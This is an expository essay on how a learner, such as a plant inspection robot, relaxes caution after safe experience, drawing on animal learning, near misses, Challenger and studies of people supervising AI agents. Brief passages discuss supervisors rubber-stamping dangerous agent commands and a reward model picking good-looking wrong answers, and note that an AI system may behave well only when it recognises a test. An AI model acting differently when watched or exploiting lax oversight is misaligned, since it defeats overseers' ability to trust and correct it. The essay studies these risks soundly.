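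The first row shows latent inhibition. After one leak in the storage hall, the robot averages it with its safe visits there and estimates only about a 15% chance of a leak on the next visit. After one leak at a hot pipe in the boiler house, it estimates about a 50% chance of another there. A robot with no safe visits at all would estimate about a 66% chance of a second leak. Safe exposure in the storage hall therefore slows learning much less in the boiler house than in the hall.

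The second row is more surprising because, after a hundred visits to one room, the robot probably puts even an uneventful visit to a hot pipe elsewhere into a new group. A long record under identical conditions narrows what the robot counts as part of the group, so more visits to the storage hall make it less likely to relax its caution in other places. It needs safe visits in the boiler house to relax its caution there.

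Some animals do not seem to make these distinctions. Latent inhibition carries over from place to place in rats younger than about 22 days and in rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. Gershman, Blei and Niv reproduced this by setting α to zero, which forces every event into one group. Similarly, a program that keeps a single count of safe visits for the whole plant wrongly relaxes its caution everywhere after safe visits to one area.

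The model works well for deciding when to keep records separate, but poorly for deciding how the robot should respond to a leak. In the storage hall, where the robot probably drives fastest, one leak hardly changes its expectations. A designer could use the model's groups to limit trust and still have the robot return to approaching slowly immediately after any leak.

### When the place matters

A robot that treated every room as unrelated to the others would have to relearn everything in each one. It can sometimes tell from its own record whether the room makes a difference. *Context-dependent learning and causal structure* (Gershman, 2016) describes an experiment in which 90 people predicted whether a customer would fall ill after eating a particular food in a particular restaurant. For one group, the same food caused illness in two restaurants, and people also expected it to cause illness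 in a third restaurant they had never seen. For another group, the harmful food differed between the two restaurants, and people mostly limited their prediction to the restaurant where they had learned it.

Gershman explains that context matters when a cue has had conflicting outcomes and the context can account for the conflict. A perfect safe record contains no conflict. If the robot has never seen a leak in either room, its record is equally consistent with the room being irrelevant and with one room being dangerous but not having leaked yet. Any reason to treat the rooms differently has to come from other evidence, such as a difference in pressure.

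Conflict may also explain why learned safety generalizes so poorly in people treated for anxiety. According to *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, the memory of danger tends to override the memory of safety in a new place, even one where nothing bad has happened. The tadpoles showed the opposite asymmetry, but they learned safety first, when nothing contradicted it. In extinction, safety is learned second and may look like a local exception. The order of learning could therefore matter more than whether the lesson is about safety or danger, though the two lines of research differ in too many other ways to settle this.

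### Changing an old belief or adding a new one

If animals start a new group when events change abruptly, a gradual change should keep the new events in the old group and alter the old belief. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, tested this in rats that had received three shocks, each with a tone. The next day every rat heard the tone 24 times. The standard extinction group received no shocks. The gradual extinction group received shocks with tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became rarer. A third group also received five shocks, but with tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so the shocks became more frequent before stopping.

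The researchers measured how much of each tone the rats spent frozen. Some rats were tested again after 30 days, and others after two shocks without the tone.

| Schedule | End of extinction, then 30 days later | End of extinction, then after two shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24%, then 28% | 13%, then 54% |
| Gradual | 30%, then 22% | 26%, then 32% |
| Reversed | 27%, then 34% | 23%, then 56% |

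Fear returned least after gradual extinction. The number of shocks cannot explain this, because the reversed schedule had just as many. The day after extinction, however, the standard group froze least, so the benefit took time to appear. In *Corrigendum*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) removed a rat they had wrongly included, and the main result did not change.

The original latent-cause model could not explain why the order of the shocks mattered. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022) had to add several assumptions in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, including that recent events count for more. Their version assigns all the gradual trials to one cause but splits the reversed trials between a dangerous cause and a safe one. They fitted its parameters to the results, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

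In *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024) made the shocks weaker instead of rarer, halving their strength each day before stopping them. This also reduced the return of fear, although not on every test. Giving the same weak shocks in a scrambled order did not help, and neither did dropping straight to the weakest. When the rats had learned the fear in a different place, or three weeks before extinction began, gradual extinction led to more fear than the standard method. Apparently the change of place or the delay, combined with the weaker shock, was enough to start a new group.

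The evidence in people is mixed. *The effect of gradual extinction training* (Wang, Luck and colleagues, 2024) repeated the three schedules with 108 participants, but those on the gradual and reversed schedules never stopped expecting shocks, so the comparison was inconclusive. Some of them may have noticed the pattern.

Unlike a therapist, who wants the old fear to change permanently, plant operators usually want to keep the record of danger. When an engineer replaces the seal on a leaking valve, the robot should start a new record for the repaired valve and keep the old record in case the new seal fails in the same way.

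Gradual changes can also be dangerous. If a valve gets slightly worse at each visit, a learner that compares each visit with the last may never notice. Under the ask-for-help rule, the learner avoids this drift by comparing each situation only with those the mentor has judged.

### What similarity should measure

That rule is safe only if the designer measures distance so that nearby situations are similarly dangerous. For example, two valves may look identical on camera even though one holds back forty times as much pressure as the other.

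Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, compared two ways of measuring novelty in a language model's answers. The model wrote up to 512 answers to each maths problem, and a second program, called a reward model, scored them and chose the highest-scoring one. With more answers to choose from, the reward model increasingly picked ones that looked good but were wrong. Its accuracy on school-level problems peaked at about 79% and then fell to about 71%.

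To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a penalty for novelty from each score. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representations of typical answers. A large prediction error on a new answer meant that it was unusual in features the reward model had learned to represent. For comparison, they trained another network to predict the output of a network with random weights, whose output changes with differences of any kind.

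With 512 answers and the best weight for the penalty, the task-relevant signal raised accuracy from 71.2% to 81.0%. The random signal raised it to only 74.9% and slightly lowered the best accuracy achievable with fewer answers. General novelty is therefore a poor substitute for novelty in task-relevant features.

This comparison used one small language model and one set of problems. The better signal responded partly to format, since typical answers followed the required layout and many bad ones did not. It measured whether an answer resembled the usual ones, which were often right in this case. In a robot, a similar signal could make a badly maintained valve look safe if most valves in the plant were badly maintained.

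Yu and colleagues found that larger prediction networks reproduced the reward model's features more closely but led to slightly lower accuracy, probably because they also predicted unusual answers well, which made novelty harder to detect. Designers should choose a novelty detector by testing it on unfamiliar cases, since low error on familiar ones can be misleading.

The robot cannot learn which features matter from leaks it has never seen. But it could learn to predict pressure and temperature from its camera and microphone, or the designer could supply those measurements. Those measurements would be a better basis for judging similarity than the valve's general appearance.

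### Testing close variants

Even a good measure of similarity fails if the robot misidentifies what is in front of it. The robot's trust applies to a type of valve, and it uses its camera to identify the type, so a recognition error can lead it to trust the wrong valve.

Current AI models are uneven at simple visual tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), each group has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to get every variant right on every repeat, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models'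 wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The drop in accuracy from single answers to whole groups is still informative. Each group has 16 answers, from four tries at each of four questions. If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 right in only about 61% of groups. The best models did much better than that, so their errors must cluster in particular questions or groups.

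Clustered errors are easier to find only if someone tests the right variants. A robot might recognise a valve correctly in hundreds of ordinary photographs but fail whenever the handle points left. At three visits a day, a 3% error rate would produce a wrong label about every 11 days. The serious mistakes are those that give an unknown valve a trusted valve's label.

### Setting the boundary for the valve

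The designer can set the robot's boundary of trust in six steps.

1. List what could make a valve vent, using drawings and accident reports from other plants, and describe each valve in those terms. The list might include pressure, temperature, the material of the seal and whether the camera arm touches the valve. The room belongs on it too, because it can stand in for causes nobody has thought of, such as vibration.

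2. Mark the conditions that the safe record covers. If all the informative visits were to pipes between 20°C and 45°C at less than 3 bar, trust ends at those limits. An engineer can widen them after enough safe exposures near the edge, but should compare each proposed limit with the original ones, so that many small extensions don't add up unnoticed.

3. Give similar valves a head start only where there is an engineering reason. A larger model with the same seal and vent might start with a 2% chance of being dangerous instead of 10%. One that merely looks similar should start at 10%.

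4. Let danger spread further than safety. After a leak, the robot should approach every valve slowly if it shares a possible cause with the one that leaked, such as the same seal, until an engineer finds out what happened.

5. Test recognition on groups of close variants, with different lighting, angles, dirt and neighbouring equipment. A type should pass only if the robot labels every variant correctly every time. If the robot is unsure of a label in service, it should treat the valve as new.

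6. Try out the boundary on invented cases before the robot uses it. A trusted valve with a new coat of paint should remain trusted, while an identical-looking valve on a 40-bar pipe should not. If the robot then approaches so many valves slowly that it can't finish its round, the plant should gather safe exposures under more conditions, preferably in a test cell. Removing pressure from the description would also speed up the round, but only by hiding the difference between the two valves.

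## Hazards that have not struck yet

The limits of the robot's trust in the valve depend on a list of what could make it vent, and that list may be incomplete. If a hazard is missing from the list, the robot can rely only on its record of safe exposure, which is useless against some hazards however long it grows.

Russell (1912), in *The Problems of Philosophy*, gives the example of a chicken. A man feeds it every day of its life, and it expects food whenever it sees him, until the day he wrings its neck. Russell adds that people, too, expect something to happen again simply because it has happened a certain number of times.

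### When counting cannot help

The likelihood ratio of a safe exposure is the number by which it multiplies the odds of danger. Suppose a farmer is certain to feed a chicken on each of its first 99 days, whether the plan is to kill it on the hundredth or keep it as a pet. The ratio for each meal is then 1, because the meal was certain either way. If the odds that the farmer means to kill the chicken start at 1 to 9, they are still 1 to 9 after 99 meals. The chicken could learn of the danger from the fate of older chickens, but not from its own record.

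The robot can be in the same position. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new type of valve vents on half of all touches in frost, and never in warmer weather. Over one summer, the robot safely touches valves of this type 300 times. By the zero-failure formula, that rules out an average hazard rate above about 1%. But the summer touches would have been safe whether or not the type is dangerous in frost, so the chance that it is dangerous is still 10%, and the first touch in frost has a 5% chance of causing a leak. One safe touch in frost would halve the odds that the type is dangerous.

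### What safe visits are worth

| Why the record is clean | Example at the plant | What a safe visit is worth |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is too rare for the sample | A valve vents on 1 touch in 10,000 | Weak evidence |
| The harm comes late | A touch starts corrosion that takes two years to cause a leak | Nothing until the two years have passed |
| The harm builds up | Each touch loosens a clamp | Little, and it can point the wrong way |
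| The trigger has not occurred | A valve vents only in frost | Nothing |
| The hazard rate changes | A sound seal perishes | Weak evidence that goes out of date |
| An adversary is waiting | An intruder leaves the valve alone until the robot stops checking it | Nothing, or evidence pointing the wrong way |
| Only survivors keep records | The vapour destroys the robot and its log | Nothing, unless someone counts the missing robots |

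When harm is very rare, each safe exposure still lowers the probability of danger, but only slightly. If a dangerous valve vents on 1 touch in 10,000, 1,000 safe touches reduce the probability that a valve is dangerous from 10% to about 9.1%.

Wear is more troublesome because the risk from the next touch can rise even as the robot gains evidence that nothing is wearing out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the robot's touches are loosening a clamp. If they are, the clamp will break within the first 1,000 touches and is equally likely to break on any of them. The chance that it breaks on the first touch is 10% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. After 900 safe touches, the chance that the clamp is loosening has fallen to about 1.1%. But a loosening clamp must now break within the next 100 touches, so the chance that it breaks on the next one is 1.1% of 1 in 100, or about 1 in 9,100, which is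 slightly higher than on the first touch.

A missing trigger can mislead experts too. Chaikin's *The Next Accident* describes a widespread belief at NASA before the Apollo 1 fire of 1967 that Apollo would not have a fire because the Mercury and Gemini spacecraft had used pure oxygen without one. In Apollo, the oxygen surrounded exposed wiring and flammable materials. If no spark occurred on the earlier flights, they provided no evidence about what a spark would do.

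When the hazard rate can change, past safe approaches become weaker evidence of present safety over time. Suppose that a harmless valve has a 2% chance of becoming dangerous each month, and that a dangerous one vents on 1 careless approach in 100. Even with three careless approaches a day, all of them safe, the robot can never bring the chance of danger below about 2.2%. That is twice the 1 in 90 at which relaxing became worthwhile in the earlier example. If the valve's chance of becoming dangerous were 2% a year, the lowest level would be about 0.2%, and the robot could relax.

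When an adversary is involved, a clean record can be evidence of danger. Suppose a farmer fattening a chicken for slaughter never misses a meal, while someone keeping it as a pet forgets one day in a hundred. Each meal is then slight evidence that the chicken will be slaughtered, and 100 days without a missed meal raise the probability from 10% to 23%. Between people, a clean record usually doesn't show whether the other side is dangerous. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, describe how calmly South Koreans react to North Korean missile tests, of which there were 147 between 1984 and March 2020. A state preparing an attack would test missiles, but so would one that only wanted to look threatening. An AI system's good conduct during a test may likewise fail to predict its conduct elsewhere, particularly if it can recognise the test.

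When a hazard destroys both an agent and its log, the surviving logs show no harm. Suppose that 100 robots are each sent to touch valves 100 times, and each touch has a 1% chance of destroying the robot and its log. About 37 robots return. Their logs contain 3,700 touches and no harm, so the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of about 0.08% on the risk per touch, less than a tenth of the true rate. The evidence of the hazard is the 63 missing robots, so whoever reviews the logs should start from a list of all the robots that went out.

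### Wildlife that grows used to people

In 2015 Geffroy, Blumstein and colleagues suggested that tourists might make wild animals easier prey. Writing for general readers, Blumstein (2015) argued that harmless visitors teach animals to ignore people. They may also keep predators away, and animals living behind this "human shield" may respond less to predators as well. Blumstein called the idea speculation, but added that familiarity with people had already made some species more vulnerable to poachers.

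Meeting a harmless tourist is no evidence about whether a leopard is nearby (the likelihood ratio is 1), because the tourist would be just as harmless either way. Days without an attack are also weak evidence if the tourists were keeping the leopards away. An animal that kept separate records for people and predators would therefore have no reason to relax about predators.

Some findings suggest that animals used to people also become less cautious towards other things. Blumstein cited fox squirrels that were used to people and responded less to predator sounds. *Nature-Based Tourism and Prey Vulnerability to Predators* (Geffroy, Samia and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which pigeons that were bolder and more docile towards people were also more likely to fall to birds of prey. But those pigeons may have been bold by temperament, in which case contact with people did not cause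 their deaths. In *Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys*, wild monkeys that were used to people approached unfamiliar objects more than other wild monkeys did. This suggests that relaxed caution can spread, though animals may react differently to predators than to unfamiliar objects.

Fitzgerald and Stronza (2016) objected that if the argument were right, domestic animals, which people have bred for tameness, should be especially easy prey, yet guppies, dogs, goats and hogs rapidly recover their defences when they return to the wild. Fitzgerald and Stronza also argued that animals near tourists let people come closer because nobody hunts there. Geffroy and colleagues replied that many studies had found the same tolerance in busy areas even where hunting did not differ, but agreed that nobody had properly tested whether this tolerance transfers to predators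 in the wild. Arlinghaus, Alós and colleagues (2016), in *Consumptive Tourism Causes Timidity, Rather Than Boldness, Syndromes*, pointed out that tourists who hunt and fish make animals more timid.

Later research has not settled the question. According to *Animals lose fear of predators rapidly after they start encountering humans* (2020), Geffroy and colleagues found a loss of fear of predators when they combined data on many traits, but said they needed more data to tell whether tourists alone could cause it. Allan, Bailey and Hill (2021), in *Consistency in the flight and visual orientation distances of habituated chacma baboons*, measured how close baboons let people come, both before and after a leopard killed one of the troop. The baboons tolerated people about as much after the attack as before, as one would expect if they judge people and leopards separately. This is only indirect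 evidence that they had kept their fear of leopards, because the researchers measured reactions to people.

A human shield may also be temporary. *Breaking the human shield* describes an experiment in an African reserve in which spotted hyenas avoided places where researchers played threatening human voices by day, and prey animals took refuge there. But hyenas can grow used to people too, and the prey's past safety would then be a poor guide to future risk. Similarly, if a plant's operators happen to lower the pressure before each of the robot's rounds, its visits will be safe only until somebody changes the timetable.

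### Rare events learned from experience

People often act as though events they have rarely or never experienced are less likely than they are. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw only two buttons, pressed them as often as they liked to see sample outcomes, and then chose one for a real payoff. In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was the better choice on average, and 64% of those who had read the odds took it, compared with 28% of those who had sampled. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

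Small samples explain much of this. The students who sampled stopped after a median of 15 presses, or about seven per button. An event with a 10% chance per press has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven presses. On average across the problems, 78% of these students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. They confirmed that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but some of it remained when sampling error had almost disappeared. Larger samples would therefore narrow the gap but not close it. The pooled gap was smaller than in the original experiment. Hertwig and Wulff put it at 18.7 points for choices between a risky and a safe option, and 7 points when both options were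 risky.

Hertwig and colleagues thought this might help explain why doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. Parents can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after one common vaccine, while a doctor may have given it for years without seeing a case. An operator who has walked past the valves for ten years may disagree with a safety engineer for the same reason. The designer should not count the operator's calm as further evidence of safety beyond the plant's record, because both come from the same ten years.

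### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by chance, did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and a group of NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Both groups rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure.

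In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt the situation was safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A safety review that collects only that estimate from engineers could therefore miss the change, so it should also examine how much risk they are willing to take.

The right response to a near miss depends on how strongly it indicates danger. Suppose a dangerous type of valve sprays the robot without damaging it on 1 in 20 careless approaches, and a harmless type does so on 1 in 200, perhaps by shedding condensation. One spray multiplies the odds of danger by 10, and the robot would need about 229 safe careless approaches to bring the odds back to their previous level. If the robot logs only damage, it will record the spray as another safe visit.

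A near miss in which a backup worked is some evidence that the backup is reliable. But at 95% confidence, one success rules out only failure rates above 95%, and seven in a row rule out only rates above 35%.

People's caution after a near miss also depends on how they describe it to themselves. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, who found that people took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Dillon explains in *Close encounters* that people who see it as a disaster that almost happened are more likely to take precautions. In the robot's log, "spray reached the arm, 10 cm from the camera" is therefore a better entry than "no damage".

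### The Challenger launches

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Gas had also damaged O-rings on earlier flights. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA tested the joint after the first case and thought it understood the cause. The next launch went well, but the damage recurred a few launches later. Each time the secondary ring held, and NASA waived its own requirements so that flights could continue with minor damage.

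The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decisions that led to the Challenger accident and concluded that it was due to mistake, not misconduct. The official inquiry had found production pressure, broken rules and a cover-up, which suggested that managers had knowingly gambled. Vaughan calls what happened the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept departures from a standard as normal. Her chapter *System Effects* explains that each decision to launch made sense to the people who made it. Something unexpected happened to many parts of the shuttle on every mission, so damage to the O-rings did not stand out as a warning.

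The Challenger disaster combined misread near misses with a new trigger, cold weather. Damage on earlier flights was evidence that the joint did not work as designed, yet each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives the temperature at liftoff as 36°F, or about 2°C. No shuttle had flown in such cold, which stiffens rubber seals, so the earlier flights were poor evidence about this one.

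Vaughan's account has critics. *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) draws on a book by Allan McDonald, who once directed the booster motor project at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, and finds a larger role for pressure to launch. Chaikin also thinks the schedule distorted how decision makers saw the joint. Another objection is that if routine explains every decision, nobody could have prevented the accident or was responsible for it. But explaining why a choice seemed sensible does not imply that it was the only one possible, and some of Thiokol's engineers argued against the launch the night before.

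Pressure and honest error can work together, since people in a hurry have a reason to read a doubtful record favourably. But the two accounts call for different safeguards, and a plant can adopt both. If the fault lay in how NASA interpreted the damage, a better rule would have counted every damaged ring as a failure of the joint. If it lay in the pressure, the person who decides when to relax precautions should not also be responsible for keeping to the timetable.

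### People who supervise AI agents

Human supervisors also relax as they gain safe experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, covered people who use Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. According to a summary on the site jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%.

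Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but step in more often when something seems unusual. That can be a sensible way to supervise, as long as dangerous actions look unusual. Anthropic noted that the product asked for approval of every action by default, so some of the rise in autonomy may come from users changing a setting they had never liked. The group with 750 sessions would also exclude anyone who gave up after a bad accident.

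Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment that tested vigilance more directly. Researchers had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions, and in each session they changed one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

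The testers had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing human approval with an automatic check, so ordinary users may do better. Fatigue could also explain the fall within a session. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they have not stopped reviewing altogether. They may have habituated to permission requests in particular, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

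An approval rate of 97% proves little by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. An approval is evidence of safety only if the supervisor approves dangerous requests less often than harmless ones. Suppose a supervisor approves 97% of harmless requests. Early in a session, the supervisor also approves 83% of dangerous ones, so an approval multiplies the odds of danger by 0.86. After 50 requests, the supervisor approves 95% of dangerous ones, and an approval multiplies the odds by 0.98, which is almost no evidence of safety.

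When a schedule has an agent ask a mentor for help, its guarantees assume that the mentor's answers stay good. But each harmless question may make the mentor less attentive to the next. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some time avoided such questions by switching off permission checks or telling the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer.

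### Remedies for a record that cannot grow long enough

A designer can limit how far an agent relaxes its caution according to the worst harm that could occur, however good the agent's record. In the earlier example, a leak lost 10,000 units, and a slow approach used up 1 unit while removing nine-tenths of the risk. If the worst leak would lose 1,000,000 units, a fast approach is better only if it causes such a leak less than once in 900,000 times. To show that with 95% confidence by counting safe approaches, the robot would need about 2.7 million of them, which would take nearly 2,500 years at three a day. The designer can therefore make the speed limit near such a valve permanent, because the robot's own record could never justify lifting it.

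Anthropic uses ceilings of this kind. Its automatic check should never approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Ceilings slow work down even when they are right. If a slow approach takes two extra minutes, the robot loses about 36 hours a year at a valve it visits three times a day. A ceiling also protects only against harms the designer has thought of.

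Evidence about how a valve works can replace many repeated safe exposures. Suppose that taking a valve apart reveals a dangerous design 95% of the time and never makes a harmless one look dangerous. If an engineer does this and finds nothing, the odds of danger fall to a twentieth of what they were, as they would after about 298 safe careless approaches. A 10% chance of danger becomes about 0.6%, which is low enough to relax. The inspection can also reveal, even in July, that a seal would fail in frost. But the plant has to take the valve out of service, and the engineer's explanation may be wrong, as NASA's was after the first damaged O-ring.

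A robot can learn from accidents elsewhere about harms missing from its own record. Hertwig and Wulff point out that descriptions let people learn about harmful consequences without suffering them. Pooling records also reveals rare events sooner. If a leak occurs once in 10,000 touches, a robot that touches valves 1,095 times a year will meet one about every nine years, while 20 plants with one such robot each will see one about every five and a half months. Reports from other plants can also describe failures that destroyed the equipment, which are missing from the logs of equipment that survived.

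Organisations have to look for such lessons deliberately. According to Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley argue in a study of airline safety that success tends to make organisations complacent, because they settle into routines and search less for improvements. Lessons borrowed from other plants also have drawbacks, since those plants may run their valves at different pressures, and people who only read about a rare event tend to give it too much weight. Organisations also forget lessons. Chaikin describes how quickly NASA forgot those of Challenger before the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. Managers had decided that foam falling from the fuel tank did not threaten the flight.

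If the harm is irreversible, the designer may decide that the robot should never relax its caution. Learning from mistakes is of little use when the first mistake kills someone, and even a long safe record may be equally likely whether or not the hazard is present (a likelihood ratio of 1).

### The harm that permanent caution does

Lasting caution also does harm, though the harm is harder to see. *Are Human Super-Predators Always Super-Scary?*, an analysis of many studies of wild animals, found that some species change their behaviour considerably around people who pose no threat, which may use up energy and cause chronic stress. Other species changed little even though people hunted them, so the same animals could be too cautious around walkers and not cautious enough around hunters.

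The losses can continue after animals appear to have relaxed. Uchida and Blumstein (2021) found that, over 15 years, marmots on average let people come closer before fleeing, although those that fled at greater distances became warier with repeated approaches. Marmots in highly disturbed colonies also gained less weight than those in quieter ones, so getting used to people had not removed all the harm. The comparison does not separate the effect of caution on weight gain from other effects of living near people.

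The robot's caution can also hurt people. Suppose slow approaches cut its evenly spaced rounds from three a day to two. A leak that starts at a random time somewhere else in the plant will go unnoticed for six hours on average instead of four. If leaks elsewhere are more common than leaks caused by the robot, the slower robot may make the plant more dangerous overall.

Caution that depends on human attention may not last. If a robot asks permission for every touch, its operator may be approving almost everything after 50 requests. False alarms do not always have this effect. Dillon cites a study by Dow and Cutter of people in South Carolina, where some residents evacuated in 1996 before Hurricane Bertha, which did not strike there. The needless evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. But evacuations are rare and memorable, so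 this finding may not apply to an operator who sees dozens of requests in a morning.

Permanent rules should therefore be few, and each should forbid an action the robot can easily do without. A rule against touching a pressurised valve while a worker stands beside it is a good candidate, because the robot can come back when the worker has gone.

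## Keeping caution recoverable and testing that it is

Habituation suppresses an animal's caution without erasing it, so part of it returns after a rest or a strong disturbance. A program can permanently overwrite its old settings, so a designer who wants a robot's caution to return must decide which settings the robot keeps and which events should restore them.

### Hermit crabs and a simulated hawk

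In *Auditory stimulation dishabituates anti-predator escape behavior in hermit crabs (Coenobita clypeatus)*, Stahlman, Chan and colleagues (2011) tested whether noise could restore a habituated response. They clamped each crab's shell in front of a screen that showed a picture of a hawk growing larger for 15 seconds. The crabs pulled back into their shells at first but stopped doing so within ten showings. When the researchers then played 10 seconds of noise at 89 decibels and showed the hawk again five seconds later, only 2 of 13 crabs hid.

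A second experiment used 50 seconds of noise at 95 decibels. This time 8 of 10 crabs hid, compared with 1 of 9 that had spent the same minute in silence. The noise was both louder and longer, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. Each crab was tested only once after the noise, so the experiment can't show how long the recovery lasts.

Noise can have the opposite effect if it continues while the danger approaches. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, crabs hid more slowly when the hawk appeared during a long noise than during a short one. Stahlman and colleagues think the long noise distracted the crabs. An alarm could similarly hamper a robot if diagnosing the alarm took so much computing time that the program processed fewer camera images. The robot should therefore stop before it diagnoses the alarm.

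### A rule for restoring caution

The designer could store the inspection robot's caution about each valve as a number between 0.1 and 1. A new valve starts at 1, and the robot approaches slowly whenever the number is above 0.3. Five instructions change it:

- After a safe visit, multiply caution by 0.95, but never let it fall below 0.1.
- For each day without a visit, close 2% of the gap between caution and 1.
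- After an alarm or another surprise nearby, raise caution to at least 0.5.
- After a software update or a move to a new place, set caution to 1.
- After a leak, set caution to 1, and from then on multiply it by 0.99 instead of 0.95 after each safe visit.

The table shows what each event does at a trusted valve, where caution has fallen to 0.1. A slow visit takes two minutes longer than a fast one.

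| Event | Caution afterwards | Slow visits before the robot speeds up | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks away | 0.32 | 2 | 4 minutes |
| Thirty days away | 0.51 | 11 | 22 minutes |
| Alarm nearby | 0.50 | 10 | 20 minutes |
| Software update or new place | 1 | 24 | 48 minutes |
| Leak at the valve | 1 | 120 | 4 hours |

The robot needs 120 safe visits to offset one leak, however many safe visits came before the leak. But after a month away, it relaxes in less than half the visits it needed the first time, much as animals habituate faster in a second series of exposures.

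These percentages are only examples. At 2% a day, the robot still drives fast after 12 days away, which is too long if a seal can perish within a week. The designer should base the rate on how quickly a safe valve can become dangerous.

An alarm usually concerns more than one valve. If six valves share the pipe where it sounded, making ten slow visits to each adds two hours in total. When nine alarms in ten are false, the robot loses 20 hours for every genuine alarm, so the rule is worthwhile only if the caution restored after a genuine alarm prevents more than 20 hours' worth of damage on average. Restoring caution at all forty valves in a room would raise the loss to about 133 hours per genuine alarm. Caution should therefore return only at valves that could share the cause of the alarm.

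Frequent false alarms could keep the robot slow permanently. At three visits a day, an alarm every three days allows only nine visits between alarms, one fewer than the robot needs to speed up. Letting the robot get used to the alarm would make it ignore a genuine one, so repairing the detector is better.

### Agents that forget danger

Restoring caution helps only if the agent retains information about what was dangerous. The rule above keeps that information in a separate record. Many trained agents instead store everything they learn in the parameters of one neural network, where further training can overwrite it.

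*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes how this happens in a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action. The agent trains on a store of its past experiences. As it learns to avoid catastrophes, they become rare in the store or drop out of it. Its estimates for those situations can then drift until it tries the dangerous action again.

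Storing more experiences doesn't solve the problem. If an agent keeps a million experiences, 50 of them catastrophes, and trains on random batches of 32, only about one batch in 625 will contain a catastrophe.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simple game where the agent earns more the higher it stands on a hill, but falls off if it goes too far. The agent soon learned to stop in time, but with more training it went back to climbing regardless of its position, and fell.

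Their remedy was a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability that a situation will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. It keeps all danger examples permanently, and they make up half of each training batch. The agent's reward falls in proportion to the predicted danger. With the fear model, agents in the hill game stopped falling within 14 runs. The benefit was less clear in the video game Seaquest, where the agent scored more points but lost lives about as often as before.

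Remembering the catastrophes was not enough, because the ordinary network did no better when the researchers trained it more often on catastrophic states. The fear model also had to predict danger early enough. In a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, some agents predicted danger only in the last five moves before the pole fell, when it was too late to correct the cart. A warning range of 20 moves worked better. The inspection robot's record of a leak should likewise include earlier readings, going back at least as long as the robot needs to stop and retreat.

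### Safe behaviour lost in an update

Training an agent for a new task can erase safe behaviour in the old one. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker trained agents to cross a small grid of ice without falling into holes, then retrained them on a grid with the holes in different places (*SafeAdapt*, 2026). After retraining, the share of safe crossings on the first grid fell from 100% to 10%. The agents still chose a safe move on 88% of the squares next to a hole, but one wrong move on the route was enough to fail.

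Elastic weight consolidation, a common protection, penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most in the earlier task. With it, 60% of crossings on the first grid remained safe. A large enough reward in the new task can outweigh the penalty.

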